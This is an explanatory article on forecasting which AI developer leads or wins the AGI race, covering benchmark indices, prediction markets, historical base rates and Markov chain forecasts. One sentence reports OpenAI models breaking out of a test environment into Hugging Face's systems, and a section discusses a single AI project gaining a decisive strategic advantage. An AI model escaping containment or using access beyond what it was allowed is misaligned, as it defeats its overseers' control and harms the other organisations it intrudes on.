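# Forecasting which developer will win the AGI race: base rates, prediction markets, scenarios and fat tails

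## What it means to forecast the winner of the AGI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with a group of Chinese developers some months behind. A developer here is an organisation that trains its own large models, not one that only builds products on other organisations' models. Forecasters estimate the probability that each developer will build AGI first, or will have the best model on some nearer date. They use the history of earlier technology races, rankings of existing models, betting prices, and estimates of who has the most computing power and talent.

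A forecast needs a checkable event, and "winning the AGI race" is not yet one. *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) notes that none of the American companies has defined it in a filing. Forecasters use at least four definitions, and the winner can depend on which one they use.

### Four ways to win

In the most literal sense, winning the AGI race means being the first to meet a stated test of AGI, so a forecast depends heavily on the test chosen. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, sets a lower bar, requiring an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he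 judged that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" there. His test leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs, so a model could pass it well before passing OpenAI's. The forecasting site Metaculus uses yet another test.

A developer can also win by having the top public model on a given date. This is far easier to check, and betting markets cover it every month, but it requires naming a ranking. A common choice is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index currently combines nine sets of tests across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In September 2026 the company issued three versions of it in about a week. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the first and 57 to 55 on the second, and the two tied at 53 on the third, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik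 yarışı*. A bettor who judged both models correctly could therefore have lost money because of the version used to settle the bet. The scores changed because Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science exam on which models already scored near the maximum, added longer and more realistic tasks, and gave more weight to tests it keeps private.

Winning could also mean gaining a lasting lead, one that rivals cannot close. The usual argument that this could happen is that AI systems will take over designing better AI systems, so the first developer to reach that point will improve faster than everyone else and the gap will widen. IBTimes Australia reported that Anthropic's published timeline puts this kind of self-improvement in early 2027. Nobody can observe that rivals are unable to catch up, so a forecaster has to substitute something measurable, such as a one-year lead on a named index, held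 for two years. Leads so far have been much smaller. On the scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress.

Finally, a developer can win by being the largest business. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). People can still dispute the winner by this measure, because ChatGPT dominates among consumers, Anthropic collects 55% of what enterprises spend on direct access to models, and Google sells much of its AI inside its office software and cloud services, where outsiders cannot easily count the revenue.

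OpenAI's position in September 2026 shows how much the winner can depend on which of these criteria a forecast uses. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on September 3 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether the newly released GPT-6 Astra qualified. If a question accepted a developer's own word, OpenAI would have had a good case for being first to AGI. But a forecast that OpenAI would win would have been wrong about the top model, since Astra trailed Anthropic's model by five points on the index at launch, and about the largest business, since OpenAI earned $7 billion less than Anthropic in the quarter that ended that month.

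### The contenders in December 2026

Anthropic has the top public model by a narrow margin. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Google then added Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61. A few weeks earlier, in late October, Carbon led with 59, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the older GPT-6 Astra at 57, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

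Fable's three-point margin depends on how much reasoning users set the models to do before answering. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at the maximum setting, but at the next setting down the leading models tie at 62, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both rivals have first places on other tests. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* puts that model at the top of an index for coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Those two scores are not quite comparable, because Astra's covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over from Fable.

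Commentators who consider more than model scores disagree about who is still in contention. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, weighed model scores, revenue, valuations and spending commitments in late November and saw only two contenders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic also saw two, but they were Anthropic and Google. Pejic's reason was that Anthropic can now raise capital on the stock market and Google has its own profits and chips, while OpenAI, whose operating loss last quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, has neither advantage. This argument is about who can keep paying for larger models, so it may prove right about 2028 but be of little use in forecasting who will be ahead next month.

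Other developers trail by more. In the late-October ranking, Meta's best model scored 50, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI 46, and Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's xAI 34. Moonshot and its Chinese competitors Z.ai and DeepSeek release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far such models lag by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Britain's AI Security Institute, studying slightly older Chinese models, had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that study, and also that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, which ranks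 models by users' votes. The gap in revenue is far larger, with China's six leading AI firms together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A short lag is some evidence that a developer can follow quickly, but weaker evidence that it can take the lead, because a follower already knows which approaches worked.

All these rankings cover only the models that developers choose to show. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved for security or biomedical work can use it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security customers, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. In July 2026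 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Standart reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The first developer to build AGI could therefore have it for some time before it affected any public ranking. Release dates also depend partly on policy. OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety testing, and that same September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower progress.

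### From evidence to a probability

Forecasters call reasoning from the particulars of a case the inside view. On this view, Google's odds looked poor in late summer 2026. In August its best models stood about 15 points below the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described how, in early September, Google's best entry ranked tenth, its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro still hadn't launched despite being promised for June, and Meta's AI chief was publicly asking "gemini who?"

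The outside view starts with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted in August that Google's previous two flagships, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had both taken first place on this index at launch. Gemini 4 Carbon did the same at the end of October.

Two successes out of two do not justify a forecast of 100%. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 3 out of 4, or 75%. That figure applies only if Google launches a flagship before the deadline. A forecaster who thought the chance of a launch in time was 60% would forecast 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

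Choosing the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable, is harder. Google had also shipped four of its cheaper, faster Flash models that summer. If those count as failures, the record becomes two out of six, and Laplace's rule gives 3 out of 8. Leaving them out seems fair, since Google does not build Flash models to top rankings, but a forecaster can nearly always find some reason to drop an inconvenient case. The choice is even harder for AGI because there have been no past AGI races, so the class has to come from other technologies or from contests over lesser models. Most careful forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it for the particulars, and much of their disagreement is about how far to adjust.

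In a prediction market, traders do that weighing. The exchange sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. When a contract costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain ten cents by buying it, and one who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain by selling. Their trades push the price towards a level where neither wants to trade further, which is why people read 60 cents as a probability of about 60%. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money distort the price. The probability also applies to the event as defined in the contract's written rules, called the resolution criteria, which may differ from what a buyer had in mind.

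A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. For example, Anthropic might automate most of its research in 2027, its models might pull away from Google's, and a government might then step in. Adding detail makes such a story more convincing but less likely. If it has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Scenarios are useful because they draw attention to mechanisms that no base rate contains, but they need not carry any probability, and events that depart from one do not show that its author was wrong. A forecast, by contrast, has to spread 100% over every outcome, including "none of these", which makes it possible to score.

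### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, rewards calibration together with the willingness to say something more informative than "anyone could win". For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares. Zero is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible. (For yes-or-no questions many forecasting sites count only the "yes" side, which halves the score.)

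Suppose a forecaster gives three contenders, A, B and C, chances of 60%, 25% and 15%, and A wins. The squared errors are 0.4² = 0.16, 0.25² = 0.0625 and 0.15² = 0.0225, which add up to a score of 0.245. Someone who knew nothing and gave each contender a one-third chance would have scored 0.667. The table also includes a much more confident forecaster. Its last column shows the average score each forecaster could expect if the true chances were 60%, 25% and 15%.

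| Forecast for A / B / C | A wins | B wins | C wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.245 | 0.945 | 1.145 | 0.555 |
| Equal thirds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 0.015 | 1.715 | 1.715 | 0.695 |

The forecaster in the top row is assumed to have the chances exactly right, and has the best average score. The forecaster who said 90% has the worst average, worse even than the person who knew nothing. But A has a 60% chance of winning, and if A wins, the overconfident forecaster gets by far the best score and presumably the credit.

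A single race cannot show whether a forecast was calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts and one result is compatible with any probability other than 0 or 100%. If a forecast gives developer A a 60% chance of winning and A loses, that does not refute the forecast, which allowed for a loss four times in ten. Testing calibration takes a fairly large number of forecasts. Over 100 independent events, each with a true chance of 60%, the share that happens will typically miss 60% by about five percentage points. A hundred results are therefore only just enough to distinguish a forecaster whose 60% predictions come true 60% of the time from one whose 60% predictions come true half the time.

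AGI will be reached first only once, so forecasters can't build a track record on that question. They can build one on smaller questions, such as which developer will top a given index at the end of each month, and hope that the skill carries over. These questions are not fully independent, because one strong model can determine the answer for several months in a row. They also test judgement about which model will rank first, and a person may be very good at that without having any particular insight into who will reach AGI first or whether a lead will last.

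## Past technology races: how often the early leader won

To estimate a base rate from past technology races, a forecaster chooses a reference class, defines "leader" and "win", counts how often the leader won, and adjusts for how AGI differs. Across two sets of past cases, one of weapons and spacecraft and the other of consumer products, estimates of the early leader's chance of winning range from about one in ten to about two in three. Much of that range comes from different definitions of "leader" and "win".

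### Races between the superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), listed six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought strategically important, and estimated for each how long the second country took to match the first.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
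| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads (MIRV) | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 |

The median gap is 20 months, but three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are at least three years. Bostrom calls the figures very approximate, and his notes show how much they depend on definitions. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb ends in 1955, with the first Soviet test in which fusion supplied most of the power. The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb with some fusion in August 1953. Counting that test cuts the gap to about nine months and the median of all six gaps to under seven months.

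The table records who reached each milestone first but not who was ahead beforehand, so it cannot directly show how often an early leader won. One way to estimate this is to treat the country that reached one milestone first as the leader in the race for the next. The United States led on fission and was then first to fusion. It also deployed the first ICBM and then the first MIRV. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and then the first person, but then lost the race that FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) calls "America's dash to the moon". The leader therefore won three of four races, which gives an estimated 67% (4/6) chance of the leader winning under Laplace's rule.

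This figure depends on which milestone counts as winning the ICBM race. Bostrom uses deployment, but the timeline in *Are you really in a race?* lists the first successful Soviet ICBM test in August 1957, about two years before the American deployment. If the first test counts as the win, the Soviet Union led on ICBMs and then lost the race to MIRVs. The leader's record falls to two out of four, and the estimate to 50%.

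Laplace's rule also starts from even odds, which suits a race between two superpowers but not one between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With three contenders, the equivalent correction adds one imaginary win for each contender, so three wins in four races becomes 4/7, or 57%, and two wins in four becomes 3/7, or 43%. A forecaster could defend any figure from 43% to 67% using the same four races.

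### How large a lead would be decisive

Bostrom collected these gaps to judge whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. His answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough for the first project to finish before the second has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. The historical gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so Bostrom concludes that either outcome is possible in a takeoff of intermediate length.

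Even when two takeoffs overlap, the leader may finish with a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is fairly slow for the first nine months, then very fast for the last three, once the AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months in and still three months from its own acceleration. If progress were instead even across the year, the follower would be halfway there when the leader finished, and the leader's advantage would be much less clear.

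The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, before a small group can use them to dominate. The group normally does better by selling the technology, and the rest of the world, being much larger, soon overtakes it in research. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. The leading developers now have budgets in the tens of billions, so by the same arithmetic they would need a jump of a few hundredfold, and nothing in Bostrom's table comes close to that. The United States did not take over the world during the four years when it was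 the only country with atomic bombs.

Adding competitors also narrows the expected gap between first and second place, but Bostrom points out that it does so only slowly if completion times follow a bell curve. If equally good projects finish at independent times with a standard deviation of one year, the expected gap is about 13.5 months with two projects, 10 with three, 8 with five and 6.5 with ten. Going from two superpowers to three AI developers would therefore shorten the expected lead by about a quarter.

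### Pioneers in consumer markets

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from cameras to disposable nappies. They identified the market pioneer, the first firm to sell the product, in 36 of the categories. By the time of the study, 47% of these pioneers had failed, meaning that their brand was no longer on sale in that category. Pioneers had an average market share of 10%, and only four of the 36, or 11%, led their market.

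Earlier research had made pioneers look far more successful. *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (Urban et al., 1986) analysed 82 brands in 24 categories and found that earlier entrants tended to have larger market shares. It estimated that the second brand to enter could expect 71% of the pioneer's share and the third 58%. Studies of PIMS, a large database of businesses, put pioneers' average market share at about 30% and found that almost half of pioneers led their markets.

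Golder and Tellis thought that survivor bias explained much of the difference. These databases contained only businesses that still existed, so failed pioneers were missing. PIMS also relied on one informant to classify each business, and informants called 52% of the businesses "one of the pioneers". Success makes people's memory of who pioneered a market unreliable. About 30 other manufacturers already made copying machines when Xerox launched its copier in 1959, yet many people think of Xerox as the pioneer.

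To avoid both problems, Golder and Tellis drew on 450 articles and 125 books, looking for accounts written while each market was forming and checking them against one another. This let them find firms that had since disappeared and count them as having no market share. If all pioneers average a 10% market share and only 53% of them survive, the survivors must average 10 / 0.53, or about 19%. So excluding failures accounts for roughly half of the difference between 10% and 30%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mostly to misidentified pioneers. For example, Urban and colleagues had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

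Their choice of products does not seem to have caused the pioneers' poor results. The last of their three samples consisted of seven categories with famous pioneers, which should have favoured the theory that being first is an advantage, but even there pioneers led in only two.

The successful firms were what Golder and Tellis call early leaders, which had the largest market share when the market began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

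| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |
| Still led, durable goods only | 11% | 61% |

The firms leading at the time of the study had entered even later, on average 20 years after the pioneers. The delays were shorter in markets that began after the Second World War: five years for early leaders and 11 for current ones. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, IBM entered the market in 1953, and by 1955 IBM dominated it.

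Golder and Tellis suggest that early leaders succeeded because they saw the opportunity and committed large resources to it. They could not confirm this from their data because they did not control for price, advertising or product quality. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) examines how latecomers overtake pioneers and emphasises innovation. It cites Gillette, which overtook Star, the pioneer of safety razors, by repeatedly improving its product.

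Other marketing researchers continued to report an advantage for pioneers after 1993, and found that it held under several definitions of a market. Much of their evidence still relied on industry representatives to identify the pioneer. The two sets of findings could both be true, since early entrants that survive may do better than late ones even if the very first entrant often fails.

### The Human Genome Project against Celera

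People disputed who had won the race to read the human genome even after both sides had announced their results. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was planned to take 15 years, until 2005 (*Beyond the Human Genome Project*). For eight years it had no rival of comparable size. From 1996, its policy was to release new human sequence every day, free to anyone (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*).

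In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter founded Celera Genomics and announced that it would finish sequencing the human genome within three years, four years ahead of the public project, using a faster and cheaper method. On schedule alone, Celera was the clear favourite. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts that the public project responded by asking for more money and giving priority to a rough draft. By May 2000 the public project had 85% of the genome in draft, according to *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000), a report on that month's main genome meeting.

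On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced at the White House that the public project and Celera had both completed a first draft of the human genome. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* reported an "amicable tie" in which one side clearly led and neither had reached the finish. Bioprocess Online's *Human genome sequence declared finished at White House ceremony* (2000) reported universal agreement that the public project was "months to years behind Celera", but also agreement that Celera might not have finished its draft so soon without the public data. A commentary published 20 years later, *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy*, credits the tie to the Clinton administration's statecraft.

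The two sides published in the same week of February 2001, as they had agreed at the White House. Celera had combined its own sequence with the public project's, according to *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism*, and charged for access to the result. "We have virtually the same information and conclusions," Venter said at the press conference, as Coghill reported in the trade publication BioWorld. The public project completed its reference genome in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

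Suppose a prediction market had opened in 1998 on who would sequence the human genome first. It would have ended in a tie if the rules had gone by an official announcement or by publication. The public project would probably have won in 2003 if the rules had required a finished genome. A judge who went by expert opinion in June 2000 would have paid out on Celera.

Comparing the schedules also went wrong because it treated the two projects as independent. Celera's challenge led the public project to speed up, and the public project's data helped Celera. Bostrom argues more generally that seeing a rival succeed, or fearing that it will, can spur a follower to catch up. A forecast that extends each competitor's current rate of progress therefore tends to overstate how far apart they finish.

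### Choosing the reference class

Bostrom's cases and Golder and Tellis's differ so much partly because they measure different kinds of winning. The superpower races show who reached a milestone first, so they are relevant to which developer will be first to pass a test of AGI. Which developer will end up with the largest business is closer to what Golder and Tellis studied, which was who still led consumer markets decades later. For forecasting who will have the top model next month, the recent record of AI models is a far better guide than either.

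Even within one study, the forecaster has to decide which row applies. If AGI is a new product, the first company to sell it will be a pioneer, with a base rate of about 11% for leading the market in the long run. If AGI is a better version of the AI models already on sale, today's sales leader looks more like an early leader, with a base rate of 53%. The second reading seems more accurate, because customers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on these models. But 53% may be too high, since Golder and Tellis identified each market's growth phase in hindsight. They also warn that researchers who define categories narrowly enough can call every leader the pioneer of its own subcategory.

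Both lists are selective. Bostrom's includes only races in which at least two countries eventually succeeded. Many of the scientists who built the American bomb said they feared Nazi Germany would get one first, but Germany never did, so that race had only one finisher. All six of Bostrom's races also come from one rivalry, so they are less informative than six unrelated races would be. Golder and Tellis studied only products that became established, and they expect that pioneering a product that never caught on was even riskier.

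Famous races may be the wrong comparison for AGI. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses electricity and the car as counterexamples. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has electricity. If AGI is similar, someone will still be first, but being first will matter much less than most people in the field expect. The main argument against comparing AGI to electricity or cars is that AI can help design its successor, which few past technologies could do to any great extent.

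Bostrom thinks large software projects might be a closer analogy, but finds their typical lags hard to state because developers release software in instalments. His clearest example, from mathematics, is public-key cryptography. Academic researchers published two of its main ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s, which became public only later. For years, people credited the wrong discoverers, and they could make the same mistake if a developer kept an AGI secret.

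These cases are probably most useful to a forecaster as a range for the lead, from about a month to about five years. Three of Bostrom's six gaps were longer than a year, so Laplace's rule gives a 4/8, or 50%, chance that the first developer to reach AGI will be more than a year ahead of the second. Counting the earlier Soviet fusion test instead lowers the figure to 3/8, or 38%. No gap was longer than five years, so the same rule gives a 1/8, or about 13%, chance of a lead that long. Before allowing for AI that speeds up its own development, I expect the true chances of a long lead to be lower, because there are more contenders than in the Cold War races, the leading models are currently only months apart, and, as Bostrom notes, a thief can copy software onto a portable drive.

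## Who has had the most capable model since 2023

OpenAI had the most capable public model on 1,020 of the 1,183 days (86%) between 14 March 2023, when it released GPT-4, and 9 June 2026. In the six months since then, it has led on about 67 of 179 days (37%). Both counts use Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This record is a much closer comparison for the AGI race than Cold War weapons are, and it contains enough changes of leader to support a simple forecast. But it is short, and Epoch revises the scores as it adds new tests.

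### How the index turns benchmarks into one number

A benchmark usually distinguishes between models for only a few years, because at first nearly all of them fail it and later nearly all score close to the maximum. Few benchmarks can therefore compare GPT-4 directly with a model from 2026. The ECI links the two through models released in between, which were tested on some of the older benchmarks and some of the newer ones.

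Epoch's statistical model gives each AI model a capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, k, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 should score 73%, and a model at 170 should score 88%. In practice, Epoch starts with only the scores and uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit them best. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

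By mid-2026 the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, which ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from developers and benchmark creators. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by refitting the index to random samples of the benchmark scores and measuring how much each model's index score changes. For the leading models of 2026, the 90% intervals are mostly five or six points wide, equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent pace.

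### Twelve spells in the lead

The first ten rows below use Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The margin is how many ECI points the new leader scored above the previous best model.

| Developer | Model that took the lead | Date | Margin | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 1.1 | 72 |
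| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.4 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 2.8 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | about 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | about 3 September 2026 | – | about 67 |
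| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 5 | 26 by 5 December |

The last two rows are based on later reports. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, up from the previous best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, about two days before Astra, but it already led with Fable 5, so Fable 5.1's score does not affect the length of Anthropic's time in the lead.

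The final row is the least certain. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK reported, and Epoch AI described it that day as roughly tied with Fable 5.2. A small revision could therefore mean that Anthropic's latest lead ended after eight days and that OpenAI is now ahead.

All these dates are public release dates. Epoch lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date of 16 April 2025. If we counted from announcements instead, Google would not have had the top model for 16 days in spring 2025.

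GPT-4 led for a year, longer than any other model Epoch AI has scored. Epoch found that 17 models held first place after GPT-4, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch does not score models from before 2023, so an earlier model could have led for longer than GPT-4, though Epoch thinks this unlikely.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. Those were changes of model, and in the September scores only nine of them moved the lead to another developer. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model with a better one. A developer's median time in the lead over the same period was 12 weeks, so a forecaster who assumed seven would badly overstate how often the leading company changes.

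The eight replacements also help explain why OpenAI's spells in the lead lasted much longer than its rivals'. Until June 2026, neither Anthropic nor Google improved on its own top score while leading. Each took the lead with one strong model, and OpenAI overtook it before that rival released another.

### From the record to a forecast

A Markov chain describes something that moves between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The simplest version here has two states, one in which OpenAI leads and one in which another developer does. The forecaster needs only the daily chance that OpenAI loses the lead and the daily chance that it wins the lead back.

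Up to 9 June 2026, OpenAI had led for 1,020 days and lost the lead five times, a rate of 0.49% per day. The other developers had led for a combined 163 days and lost the lead four times, a rate of 2.45% per day. They lost it to OpenAI every time, so Anthropic and Google never took it directly from each other.

Suppose OpenAI has a 50% chance of leading today. Tomorrow's chance is the chance that it leads now and keeps the lead, plus the chance that it trails now and regains the lead: 0.5 × 0.9951 + 0.5 × 0.0245, or 51%. Repeating the calculation raises the figure a little each day until the two flows balance. If p is OpenAI's chance of leading at that point, then

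p × 0.49% = (1 − p) × 2.45%

and p is 83%. The average lengths of the spells give the same answer. OpenAI's averaged 204 days and the others' averaged 41, so in a typical cycle of 245 days OpenAI leads for 204. The result is slightly lower than the 86% in the raw record because that record happens to begin and end with an OpenAI spell.

In the long run, the current leader makes no difference to this forecast. Over a few weeks it matters a great deal. The effect of the starting state halves about every 23 days, which gives these chances that OpenAI will be leading:

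| Days ahead | If OpenAI leads now | If another developer leads now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 49% |
| 90 | 84% | 78% |
| 365 | 83% | 83% |

If made on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, this forecast would have given OpenAI a 49% chance of leading on 9 July and a 78% chance of leading on 7 September. OpenAI was still behind on 9 July, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 1.4 points below Fable 5. By 7 September it had retaken the lead with GPT-6 Astra.

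Those two outcomes fit the forecast reasonably well, but the lengths of the leads fit it less well. Under the chain, a rival's lead had a 12% chance of lasting 86 days, as Anthropic's did, and OpenAI's next lead had a 28% chance of ending within 67 days, as it did. Neither length is very surprising, but both suggest that OpenAI is weaker than the earlier record indicated.

Adding the data up to 5 December, with Fable 5.2 still counted as the leader, lowers OpenAI's long-run share to 77% and puts its chance of leading 30 days later at 39%. If GPT-6.2 Astra has already put OpenAI in the lead, the same rates give 88%. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely would average them to about 64%. Knowing which model leads now would improve a one-month forecast more than another year of historical data would.

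### How much the 83% depends on the data

Nine changes of leader is a very small sample. If leaders lose the lead at random and at constant rates, the usual approximation gives a 90% interval of about 62% to 94% for the long-run figure. This interval accounts only for chance variation within a stable process, and the process may well have changed.

The table below shows how the estimate changes under other versions of the record. Each version, except those in the last two rows, makes one change to the September 2026 scores and stops at 9 June.

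| Version of the record | OpenAI's long-run share |
|---|---|
| September 2026 scores, unchanged | 83% |
| Leaving out GPT-4's 352 days | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro stays ahead of GPT-5.2 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro leads for 14 days | 83% |
| Fable 5 never passes GPT-5.5 Pro | 86% |
| Extended to 5 December 2026 | 77% |
| Last five spells only, to 5 December 2026 | 65% |

The three rows about particular models reflect disagreements between versions of the index. The best documented disagreement is over whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro ranks first. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led by 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.29 to 161.00 in the version Epoch AI used for its study of GPT-4's lead, and Epoch listed it as the current leader. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.48 to 161.71. A contract on the top ECI model could have paid out on Anthropic, then OpenAI, then Anthropic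 again, depending on when it resolved, even though the same two models held the top two places throughout.

New tests are one reason for such reversals. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to Epoch's benchmark collection, seven of which feed into the ECI. Each test added to the ECI slightly changes the estimated difficulty of the others, which changes the scores even of models that nobody has retested.

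Google has gained and lost entire periods in the lead in this way. In data that Epoch AI published on models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. On those scores, Google would have kept the lead past 11 December, probably until OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February. The May 2026 scores that Epoch AI used put Gemini 3.1 Pro above GPT-5.3 Codex, which would have given Google another two weeks in the lead. OpenAI leads in both cases in the September scores.

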